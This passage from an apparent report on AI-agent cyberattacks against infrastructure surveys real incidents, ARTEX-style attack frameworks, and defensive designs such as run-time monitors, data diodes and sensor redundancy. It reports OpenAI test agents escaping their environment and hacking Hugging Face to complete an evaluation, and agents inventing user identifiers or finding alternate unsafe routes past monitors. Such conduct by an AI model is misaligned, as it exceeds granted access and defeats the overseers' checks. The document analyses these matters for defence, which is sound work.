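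An agent's share of the work is a poor measure of its control, though. If an agent sends thousands of requests and a person makes only five decisions, that person can still determine who gets attacked and what gets stolen. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic described theft of information but no access to operational technology (OT).

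Anthropic called this campaign the first documented AI-enabled cybercrime on such a scale, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Others may have happened earlier. Anthropic could study the campaign because the attackers used its service. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, the model's developer has no record of what they do with it.

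### The campaign tied to Taiwan

In July 2026, attackers used a group of AI agents against a government and several energy companies, probably in Taiwan. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that over four days the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then attacked the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream, an Israeli security company, discovered the campaign, and the Financial Times made it public on 12 August.

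The agents ran most of the intrusion for human operators. Up to eight subagents worked at the same time, in 12 waves. They ranked possible routes into a system, switched to another when one failed, and researched alternatives online, which is much more than writing a script for a person to run. But TechRadar's description, "fully autonomous", goes too far, because people assembled the system and misled the models about its purpose, and Dream found the operators' own notes among the files.

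Collin Hogue-Spears, who works for the security company Black Duck, told TechRadar that the agents "invented nothing new". Every confirmed method of entry relied on a familiar kind of weakness, such as predictable passwords. The attackers' system also searched for unknown flaws, but nothing it found led to a working attack on the live systems.

The break-in at the nuclear regulator was probably less dangerous than it sounds, because a regulator holds licensing documents, inspection reports and staff records but doesn't operate reactors. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from a Chinese trade outlet, reports that the attackers stole sensitive data and credentials as they moved between systems. Neither outlet describes anyone reaching a plant's controls, though the documents could still help someone plan a later attack on a plant.

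The evidence about who carried out the attack is weaker than the headline implies. Dream didn't name a group or confirm the target, and Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment. The operators wrote their notes in simplified Chinese, the standard in mainland China. The stolen files were in traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Hogue-Spears points out that the language of the stolen files is evidence only about the victim. The notes suggest an operator from the mainland, but not necessarily one who worked for the Chinese government.

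### American water systems

By early August of that year, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states had reported intrusions aimed at their programmable logic controllers (PLCs), according to Greig (2026) in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Officials suspected Iranian involvement. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes, so the precaution made sense even if the attackers had not touched the treatment process.

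On 17 August, CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI in these attacks. Most victims were small community systems whose PLCs were open to the internet with default or weak passwords. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed 40 or 50 years of postponed maintenance and said the attackers used weaknesses that people had known about for years but never fixed.

Two days later the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and used internet scanning services to find exposed devices. People appear to have done everything except write the scripts. The agencies believed the attackers were studying facilities and preparing "to cause operational effects", but reported no such effects yet.

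The warning makes the earlier finding less certain. Sabin notes that the attackers' scripts targeted a kind of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) also mentions a September warning about attackers using AI to find and attack exposed industrial control systems, in a campaign that affected facilities including water and wastewater plants. "Affected" is a stronger word than the American agencies used, and the Canadian agency didn't explain what it meant by the word.

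Still, no agency has published evidence that AI took part in a particular attack on an American water utility, so the finding of 17 August holds in that narrow form. It doesn't show that the attackers worked without AI. They got in through weak passwords, and a person, a simple script or an agent could have tried the same default password.

How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely investigators were to find any. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone investigates, that the attackers used AI, and $d$ the chance that investigators would find a trace if they had. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

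$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 30%. If investigators would find a trace 90% of the time ($d$ = 90%), finding none lowers the probability to about 4%. If they would find one only 10% of the time, it falls just to 28%. These numbers are invented, but $d$ is probably low for a small utility that left a PLC on the internet with its default password, because such a utility is unlikely to keep detailed logs. CERT Polska could tell that an LLM had probably written a script used in the Polish attack because it had the script. A PLC that has received a command to change the pressure may contain no evidence of who or what wrote the program that sent it.

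In response to the Siemens warning, Brian Proctor, chief executive of the security company Frenos, told Greig that the reconnaissance was half of an operation to cause physical effects and that the other half would take little effort. Knowing a facility does make attackers much better able to harm it. But the second half may be harder than Proctor predicts, because in PLCBench many agents that could change a relevant value on a PLC still failed to hold the process in a harmful state.

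### ARTEX and the autumn campaigns

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that divides an attack on a network among several AI agents. The developer said it was for authorised testing, in which companies routinely pay people to attack their networks. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), others were using it to attack real victims by August. CISA calls such programs agentic offensive frameworks. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into actions. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside ones, most often Chinese.

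The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The panels show that the tool had spread, but their number isn't a count of attacks, since one panel may belong to a legitimate tester and another to a criminal with hundreds of targets.

The FBI lists energy and defence among the sectors that attackers targeted with ARTEX. It singles out two campaigns, neither of which involved a power station or a weapon. One was against financial institutions in South Korea, where attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people, and the other was against customers of a cloud backup service. An attack on an energy company counts as an attack on the energy sector even if it only affects payroll records or email.

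The largest known user of ARTEX is a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. In some cases, the group took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems, roughly an administrator's level of control. The agents searched for targets, tested passwords and explored the systems they had entered.

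The FBI says ARTEX needs very little human input once someone has set the goal, while the Canadian agency says attacks are "not yet fully autonomous" because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. Both can be true, since the FBI is describing what the program allows and the Canadian agency is describing how attackers use it. Attackers who could leave an agent unattended may still prefer to watch it, so that it doesn't get noticed and lose access to a valuable network.

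### Government notices in November and December

On 21 November the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months, but stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had broken in. Nine days later, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) reported that the government had detected unauthorised activity inside its own networks over the past several weeks. The activity "appears" to have come from attackers using AI-enabled tools, but that wording leaves open how much the AI did. The statement covers networks and information and does not mention industrial equipment.

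Italy's national incident response team warned on 23 November that agentic AI could compromise numerous systems within a few hours (Italpress, *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, 2026). *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which a coordinating agent assigned work to five others, covering every stage from finding targets to keeping access afterwards. These agents ran most of the intrusion. Faisal writes that there was "no human in the loop", but a person may still have been giving orders to the coordinating agent. Faisal names no victims and describes no physical effects.

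Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) quotes Andrea Quacivi, the head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, urging chief executives and senior officials to fix old weaknesses immediately. He said this technological debt could become fatal. Inglis said something similar about the water utilities, where nobody had found evidence of AI.

Switzerland provided better information than most countries because it updated its figures. On 24 November, the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported the country's first confirmed cases, including attacks on operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The attackers acted "with the assistance of an AI agent" and compromised the victim's IT systems in every case the agency knew of.

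Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that attackers had targeted ten institutions by 2 December and compromised only three of them.

| Swiss target | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| Financial companies | 2 | 0 |
| IT service provider | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institution | 1 | 1 |

The early success rate of 100% probably reflected who reported first. An organisation that has lost data has a pressing reason to call the authorities, while one that blocked an attack may not realise until later that an agent was behind it. The later figure of 30% isn't reliable either, because it omits attacks that nobody noticed, whether they failed or succeeded.

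None of the ten was a power or water company. Governments use "critical infrastructure" for everything a country can't easily do without, which often includes banks, public authorities and IT suppliers. A headline about AI agents attacking critical infrastructure can therefore be accurate even if no agent has reached power or water equipment.

The University of Lugano identified itself as one of the Swiss victims. Attackers took data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Alan Valnegri, the university's operations director, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a weakness in software for making forms. The logs showed that the attacker opened all the files at the same time. This is good evidence that no person was clicking on them one by one, but an ordinary script can also open thousands of files at once. To tell an agent from a script, an investigator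 would look for signs that the software had responded sensibly to something unexpected.

In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirmed at the start of December that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but that attackers still use the same methods and exploit the same weaknesses. It defined the tools as automating stages of an attack, so the incidents could include both tools that assist a person and tools that run most of an intrusion. The document gave no count of incidents and didn't mention OT.

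The most recent notice is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December. Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", so the term doesn't mean that the attackers have an unusually powerful system. The FBI said that campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world in multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It described agents automating stages of the attacks, from reconnaissance to data theft, but did not describe any damage to equipment.

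*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the FBI widened its November warning from one tool to the whole class of such tools. The wider warning is sensible because an attacker can replace ARTEX in an afternoon, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret. "Automated" can describe anything from a program that tries passwords to a team of agents that plans its own attack, and the FBI named no victims whose cases an outsider could examine.

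### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and they went beyond the limits of the test. No outsider had hijacked them, and no employee had ordered an attack. An Army official later called the incident a "reality check" when discussing Project Griffin.

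OpenAI described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. According to CBINEWS, the models escaped their training environment and hacked Hugging Face to complete a security evaluation. The agents had spent months asking each other for help, setting up message boards and developing their own communication protocol.

The agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, to complete a test, which resembles the specification gaming described earlier. They could have done this without wanting to harm the company, by treating its computers as a way to finish their task. An agent at an industrial plant with a badly chosen goal could treat a neighbouring control system the same way.

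Agents that can leave each other messages can share what they learn, which is a less mysterious explanation for the "hive mind" that CBINEWS says the agents formed. The agents could also get out of the environment they were meant to stay in, a fairly ordinary security failure that the metaphor hides.

On the scale used for the other cases, the agents ran the whole attack. There is no report that it reached OT or a government system, or had any physical effect. It matters for infrastructure because an operator who plans only for outside attackers would miss an attack like this. A network monitor that trusted the company's own agents might also have missed it.

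### What the public record misses

An AI attack becomes publicly known only if the victim notices it, someone recognises that an AI was involved, and someone publishes the finding. If each step happened half the time, the public would learn of one attack in eight. The true rates are unknown and probably differ between a national government and a waterworks with one operator.

Some attacks are easy to miss because they resemble routine work. Hogue-Spears said the Taiwan campaign would have looked like a security scan in ordinary logs, and that the clue to the attack was what the same account did next on another system. Dream learned of the campaign by finding an archive of 1,395 files online. More careful attackers wouldn't have left the archive where Dream could find it, so the best-documented cases may well come from less careful attackers.

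The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says much of the current activity is conspicuous enough for skilled defenders to detect, but expects it to become more targeted and less visible. Reported cases could then fall even as successful attacks increase.

Governments also withhold information, sometimes for good reasons such as a continuing investigation. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA wouldn't disclose how many federal agencies were affected. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI didn't identify the agencies targeted or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents "numerous" refers to, or how sensitive the information held by the targets was.

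Secrecy makes it hard to tell which other breaches from the same period involved AI agents. The US departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and several other bodies disclosed breaches in the weeks before CISA's alert. Greig lists them alongside the AI attacks but doesn't report that an agent caused each one. Incident response companies told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That rise could be due to more AI attacks, more attackers or better detection.

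Attacks were also hard to distinguish from technical faults in mid-November, when the FBI published its ARTEX warning during a run of failures at Microsoft, large banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to stop flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of the failures, and officials had already traced several to technical faults. Staff in Poland had mistaken an attack for an engineer's error, but during a month of warnings about AI, people are more likely to mistake an error for an attack.

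The number of break-ins is uncertain because two versions of the FBI's November warning differ. The FBI's version states that a compromise of the backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, which could mean more than 2,250 break-ins. The Great Bend Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint published six days later, instead refers to "attempted sign-ins" to those systems, which could mean there were none. Victim totals compiled from news reports might therefore vary widely depending on the version used.

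Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. A vendor may have the best view of an attack, and Dream, not a government, uncovered the Taiwan campaign. But vendors gain when a threat sounds new. Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, another security company, told reporters that weaponised AI "will" disable the safety systems of critical infrastructure and cause a physical disaster, according to CBINEWS. No incident in the article supports this prediction.

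Victims also have an incentive to emphasize the role of AI, since an executive may find it less embarrassing to lose data to an advanced AI agent than to a default password. In the cases with enough detail to check, the attacker was often an advanced AI agent that got in through a default password.

### Physical effects so far

Only three of the cases involve physical equipment or a plant that stopped working.

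| Case | What AI did | What people did | OT reached | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Ran most of each intrusion | Chose targets and made the main decisions | No report of it | None reported |
| Taiwan campaign | Ran most of the intrusion | Assembled the system and directed it | No report of it | None reported |
| US water utilities | No evidence of a role | Attacked exposed PLCs | Yes | Pressure changes; boil-water notices |
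| Siemens scripts | Wrote tools | Searched for PLCs and prepared attacks | Targeted; extent of access unclear | None reported |
| British power plant | No evidence of a role | Broke in, according to press reports | Unknown | Four-day shutdown |
| ARTEX campaigns | Assisted or ran most of the intrusion | Chose targets and oversaw the work | No report of it | None reported |
| Swiss cases | Assisted | Unknown attackers used the agents | No report of it | None reported |
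| Italian campaigns | Ran most stages in at least one case | Unclear | No report of it | None reported |
| Canadian government networks | Unclear | Used AI-enabled tools | No report of it | None reported |
| CISA's incidents | Automated stages of attacks | Unclear | No report of it | None reported |
| FBI's December notice | Automated several stages | Unclear | No report of it | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Ran the attack | Set up the test, but ordered no attack | No report of it | None reported |

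The British case is the hardest to assess. Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American water intrusions. But the type of plant and the devices they reached aren't public. The attackers might have stopped the plant themselves, or its operator might have shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021.

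The Siemens scripts are the closest public link between AI and physical equipment, because their makers were apparently preparing to disrupt industrial processes. If one of those scripts later stopped a pump, AI would have contributed to the harm by writing the script, but a person, not an autonomous agent, would have carried out the attack. To show that an agent caused the damage, investigators would need records of the agent choosing its own actions and plant readings showing that one of those actions affected the equipment.

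## Design rules for agents in adversarial settings

A designer who expects a capable attacker has to assume that each part of the system will eventually fail, and then limit the damage. Official advice on doing this for agents comes mainly from three documents: the Five Eyes guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and its partners, and CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust in OT.

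All three are advisory. CISA states in a disclaimer that following its 2025 principles is voluntary. Binding rules come from other sources, such as the US regulations that allow only licensed operators to use a reactor's controls. But an infrastructure operator can make some of the advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. CISA suggests terms that require the supplier to disclose any AI in a product and let the infrastructure operator turn it off.

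The documents don't perfectly fit agents in industrial plants, because the Five Eyes agencies wrote mainly about LLM agents in office IT and the zero trust guide doesn't discuss AI. The zero trust guide's rules still apply, because the network has to check an agent's requests just as it checks any other user's.

### If the inputs are hostile

An agent that reads a contractor's report or a web page may be reading something an attacker wrote. It should read as little outside material as its task allows, and data from an industrial plant should reach it over a one-way link, so that it can't send anything back to the plant.

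CISA recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system through a staging area that staff can audit, rather than giving the system lasting access to the OT network. The strictest version uses a data diode, a hardware link that carries signals in only one direction, like the one-way links in the NRC's design for nuclear plants.

ASD's ACSC also recommends filtering for malicious instructions, but it describes input controls as only a partial remedy. That caution is justified, since researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences beat most of those defences. A data diode doesn't have to recognise an attack, but it can't stop someone from carrying malware around it on a USB stick. CISA's zero trust guide treats removable media as a significant route into isolated systems.

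The drawback is that the agent can only advise. At the fictional water utility, the operator would have to type each approved setting into the control system, because the agent could no longer send proposals to the gateway electronically. This would take a few minutes each morning for a handful of pumps, but it would be unworkable for a battery fleet that changes its output every few seconds.

A data diode also doesn't stop false readings or secrets from leaving the network. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams stay valuable to attackers for a long time. A utility could send its agent tank levels but not these documents.

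### If the agent is compromised

ASD's ACSC wants every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and be listed in a register, and other systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. An agent's credentials should expire when its job is done, and the system should check the agent's permissions at every request, not just at start-up. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs, and any request to delete logs should need a person's approval.

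These rules follow from least privilege. If a hijacked agent could extend its permissions, the damage would have no obvious limit, and if it could edit the logs, investigators might never work out what happened.

CISA's zero trust guide covers access controls for industrial plants. Engineers can set read and write permissions for individual values inside some controllers, so an agent might read every tank level but change only the level at which one pump starts. Remote users should connect through a single hardened computer, called a jump host, which can require a second proof of identity even if the old PLC behind it can't check a password. Office and plant systems should not accept each other's accounts. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks a billing agent may be able to log in to the pump controls.

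Some experimental evidence supports checking each request. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes an earlier system, the Open Agent Passport, that compares every tool call with a written policy before the call runs. No attack succeeded under restrictive policies, and the typical delay was 53 milliseconds. But this result depends heavily on how restrictive the policies were, because an agent that is permitted to do very little gives attackers very little to exploit. Such checks also don't guarantee an action's effects, as the paper points out, so a permitted command to start a pump can still overflow a tank.

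*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies a similar check to an LLM agent that responds to security incidents. Its monitor guards six operations, including destructive repairs, and doesn't receive the notes the model writes, so a hijacked model can't use them to get an operation approved. This is a good design, but the demonstration with a live model consisted of four runs, which show that the parts work together but don't establish how often the monitor would stop a real attack.

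Strict access control can be dangerous. If a pump is about to flood a building, an operator can't wait for a login server to recover. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived "break-glass" accounts that staff can use when normal access fails. These accounts would be valuable to an intruder, so the agent should have no way to obtain their passwords. CISA also generally prefers digital signatures to encryption inside a plant, because an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages are still readable.

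The weakest recommendation from ASD's ACSC is that redundant agents check each other's work. This may catch random mistakes, but agents built on the same model share its flaws, so a simpler checker of a different kind is harder to fool.

### If the output is wrong

An agent can make a harmful decision even if nobody has attacked it. CISA advises operators to set safe bounds for their equipment and to be careful with AI that acts on a process directly, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises them to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation. The zero trust guide also recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network.

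A fixed limit on an agent's actions applies whatever the cause of a bad decision. The 2017 Triton attack showed both the value of a separate safety layer and the danger of letting attackers reach it. Limits reduce efficiency and take engineering time, because someone has to understand the process well enough to choose them and to spot dangerous combinations like the one in PLCBench's evaporator.

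Run-time assurance is a way to enforce limits while a system operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its usual form, the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, such as an agent
- a monitor that watches for danger
- a simple safe controller that engineers have verified
- a switch that gives control to one or the other

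The agent runs the process most of the time, but a monitor switches control to a safe controller when the agent's next action could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers probably couldn't prove that the agent is safe. With this design, they only have to prove the safety of the monitor, the switch and the safe controller, which are much smaller.

### A monitor for a water tank

Suppose the water in a tank must never rise above 4.5 metres. It now stands at 4.25 metres, and the agent asks to start a pump that raises the level by 0.1 metres a minute. The pump may take up to three minutes to stop.

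The monitor first reads the level, $h$. It then predicts the highest level the water could reach before the pump stops, using the rate of rise $r$ and the longest stopping time $T$:

$$\hat{h} = h + rT = 4.25 + 0.1 \times 3 = 4.55$$

The prediction is above 4.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the request and the safe controller keeps the pump off. The agent can resubmit it when the level has fallen to 4.2 metres.

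The main attraction of run-time assurance in an adversarial setting is that the monitor does not use information about why the agent is trying to turn the pump on. An attacker with complete control of the agent through prompt injection gets the same refusal as an agent that has made a mistake.

But the monitor's decisions are only as reliable as its numbers. If a second pump is already running and the water is rising at twice the rate in the monitor's model, a request that the monitor allows at 4.2 metres could take the level to 4.8. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes more generally that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict, and that a monitor must hand over control early enough for the fallback to work.

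### When the monitor's sensor is wrong

Now suppose the level sensor reads 0.2 metres low. The water is still at 4.25 metres, but the monitor receives 4.05. It predicts a peak of 4.35 metres and allows the pump to start. The real level can then reach 4.55 metres, even though every part of the monitor has worked correctly. If the control room's screen uses the same sensor, the operator will also see 4.05 metres and have no reason to object.

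For an ordinary fault, the designer can add a margin. If the sensor could be wrong by up to $e$, the monitor should allow the action only when

$$h_{\text{read}} + e + rT \le 4.5$$

With $e = 0.2$, the pump may start only when the reading is 4.0 metres or less. This margin reduces the utility's usable storage by 20 centimetres and protects against a worn sensor, but not against an attacker, who can falsify the reading by a metre as easily as by 20 centimetres.

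The monitor needs independent measurements. With two gauges, it could always use the higher reading, and an attacker who controlled one gauge couldn't hide a rising level. But the attacker could make that gauge read high, so that the pump never started and the tank ran dry. With three gauges, the monitor could use the middle reading, which one false gauge couldn't push outside the range of the two accurate gauges.

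If three identical gauges share a network, anyone who breaks into it can attack all three. A better design would combine different kinds of gauge on separate wiring, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank and an ultrasonic gauge at the top. A float switch that cuts the pump's power would still be worth having in case all the gauges failed.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies similar reasoning to drones. When someone may be spoofing some of the sensors, the filter allows only control actions that are safe in every state the drone could plausibly be in. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a drone. As with the three gauges, the method works only if enough of the sensors have not been spoofed.

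*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether a monitor in a mobile phone radio network can detect when it should switch if its measurements are corrupted. Earlier work treated a monitor's errors as random, with known rates of missed dangers and false alarms. The paper found no previous study of an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs in this architecture. This gap is surprising in such an established method, and it means that most of the reassuring results apply to random errors rather than deliberate attacks.

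### Experiments with monitors

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) tests a Simplex monitor on a mobile robot. The monitor kept the robot safe both when the researchers introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the robot's control cycle, so speed is not a serious objection to simple monitors. However, the faults did not come from an attacker looking for failures the monitor would miss.

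Monitors can also help robots that take their plans from an LLM. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, cites a system of rule-based guardrails that cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. That is a large improvement in ordinary use, but an attacker with unlimited independent attempts, each with a 2.5% chance of success, would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 28 tries.

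Blocking unsafe actions doesn't make an agent useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even when enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication, and others found a different unsafe route after the monitor blocked the first. These workarounds are a good reason to have a plant's monitor check the water level instead of looking for forbidden commands, since there may be many ways to overfill a tank and the designer will probably miss one.

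### Neuro-Agentic Control

In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) combined an LLM with a forecasting model to protect a water tank, using data from the SWaT water treatment testbed. When the forecast showed the water level passing 1,000 millimetres, the LLM proposed three ways to drain water. The system estimated how each would change the forecast and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak.

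Across 15 trials with simulated attacks, the system prevented five breaches. Versions that used two older kinds of forecasting model prevented four and two.

| Forecasting model | Trials in which it acted | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, the new system's model | 8 of 15 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 of 15 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 of 15 | 2 |

The LSTM version did best at preventing the breaches it predicted, stopping all of them. But neither measure is a fair comparison, because each version's success was measured against its own forecast. In the first trial, the new system predicted a peak of 1,183 millimetres and the LSTM version predicted 1,059 for the same attack, so the LSTM version had much less predicted water to remove. No real water moved in any trial, so the study can't show which forecast was right.

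A bigger problem is that two of the three attack types the system was defending against are, as Gopali and colleagues describe them, biased or corrupted sensor readings. If only the reading has risen, the tank isn't about to overflow, and draining it is a mistake. Two of the five prevented breaches were of these types. This is the same weakness as in the tank example, except that the false reading is high instead of low.

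The system never carried out an invalid proposal, such as adding water to a tank that was already too full, but a one-line rule against doing so would have achieved the same. The study reports in its discussion that the system stopped four of the five sudden spikes, but its detailed results show three.

In the three trials where the system acted and failed, the forecast appears from the figures to have exceeded the limit within the first four time steps, so even the best proposal came too late. Each decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for most tanks but too slow for a power grid. Gopali and colleagues left attacks on the forecasting model for future work, so the study doesn't test the monitor against an adversary who knows it is there.

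### A checker that says no

A very strict checker can leave the agent with almost nothing to do. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), a group of LLM agents proposed defences for a gateway that protects small connected devices. A fixed program then checked that the defences were compatible and that the gateway had the resources to run them.

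The checker approved 4 of 500 proposals in one test and 5 of 1,000 in another. In the remaining cases, the gateway fell back on a standard defence, such as limiting and filtering traffic. A typical decision took more than 22 seconds.

Jamshidi and colleagues emphasise that the system never activated conflicting defences, but the same would be true if the checker rejected everything. On these figures, an operator could remove the LLM agents, use the standard defence at once and lose very little. The design is still sensible, because a hijacked agent can only choose from a fixed list of defences. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the checker, and the design relies on this.

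### If contact fails

An agent may lose its connection to its supervisors or to the plant that relies on it. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and it wants emergency plans to cover how staff would bypass or replace the AI. Its zero trust guide says each section of the network should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside help.

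Operators need to be able to run the system by hand if the connection fails, whether because of bad weather or because an attacker may have cut it deliberately. The best evidence for manual operation comes from real attacks. Norsk Hydro in 2019 and the pumping station in Aliquippa in 2023 both kept working by hand, with staff who knew how. A utility that buys an agent to save labour has to spend some of the savings on keeping staff practised in manual operation.

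CISA suggests testing incident response plans at least once a year and reviewing them every quarter. A small utility that also ran its pumps by hand for one eight-hour shift each quarter would need 32 hours a year, or about 1.6% of one full-time job. That is a modest amount of time, though it may be a burden for a town's only operator. CISA also advises keeping licensed copies of the engineering software on site, because a controller's backup is useless without the software to load it.

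"Safe" is harder to define than these recommendations suggest. Turning off the pump prevents an overflow, but leaving it off for two days leaves the town without water. The fallback therefore has to be a state the plant can stay in for as long as the attacker can keep the connection down. For the tank, the fallback could be the old rule that starts the pump when the water falls to two metres and stops it when the water reaches four.

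If a defensive agent stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disable it by jamming the radio, which is why the NATO design lets its agent continue alone. CISA gives two examples for people deciding whether to shut down a system or keep it running. If an intruder reaches a plant's safety network, shutting the plant down may be right, because it turns a danger to people into a financial loss. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering computer, the plant can probably keep running.

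### Low-risk tasks or machine speed

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices mature, they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. US Army officials argue that attackers now move too fast for this approach, and they want Project Griffin to respond to attacks automatically.

Griffin can hardly meet the Five Eyes standard, because an agent that defends a military network has to read sensitive data and needs enough authority to disconnect computers. The NSA, one of the agencies behind the guidance, is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon has advised against something close to what it is buying. The purchase can go ahead because the guidance is not binding.

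In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that AI could run several response plans at machine speed during simultaneous incidents. It would limit autonomous actions to narrow, reversible ones approved in advance, and keep people in charge of high-impact decisions.

The same publication recommends human approval for any "state-changing" action. Taken literally, this would include blocking a single connection, so hardly any response could be automatic. The two recommendations are compatible only if approval can be given in advance, which seems the sensible reading.

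The case for speed is sometimes overstated. Booz Allen's agents took just over 16 minutes to reach the industrial network, and the fastest ARTEX intrusions took a little under three hours. An analyst who is awake and looking at the right alert can decide in 16 minutes, but the alert may arrive in the middle of the night or among many others.

Suppose a network produces 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and an analyst needs two minutes to review each alert. Reviewing every alert before acting would take 33 hours of work a day. If software instead isolated suspicious computers immediately, catching all 10 attacks and wrongly isolating computers in 5% of the other alerts, analysts would have about 60 isolations to review, which would take two hours. However, roughly 50 people a day would temporarily lose their connection.

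On an office network, that looks like a good bargain, provided that nobody hijacks the software.

### Automatic actions that staff can reverse

Reversible containment is the most promising compromise, but the consequences must be reversible as well as the command. For example, reconnecting a PLC won't refill a tank that emptied while the PLC was offline. CISA warns that suddenly isolating OT can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents, so security staff should work out with the operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long.

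Here is how the rule might apply at a water utility.

| Action | Can staff reverse the consequences? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for ten minutes | Almost always | Automatic |
| Isolate an office computer | Usually, apart from lost work | Automatic, with a cap on the number |
| End a supplier's remote session | Usually, unless a repair is half finished | Automatic outside agreed maintenance hours |
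| Cut the link between office and plant | Yes, if the plant can run alone | Automatic only after operators have tested it |
| Stop a pump | Not if a main bursts or a tank runs dry | Operators or the plant's own safety logic |
| Delete software or restore an old backup | Often not | Human approval |
| Change the safety system | Perhaps not in time | No access for the agent |

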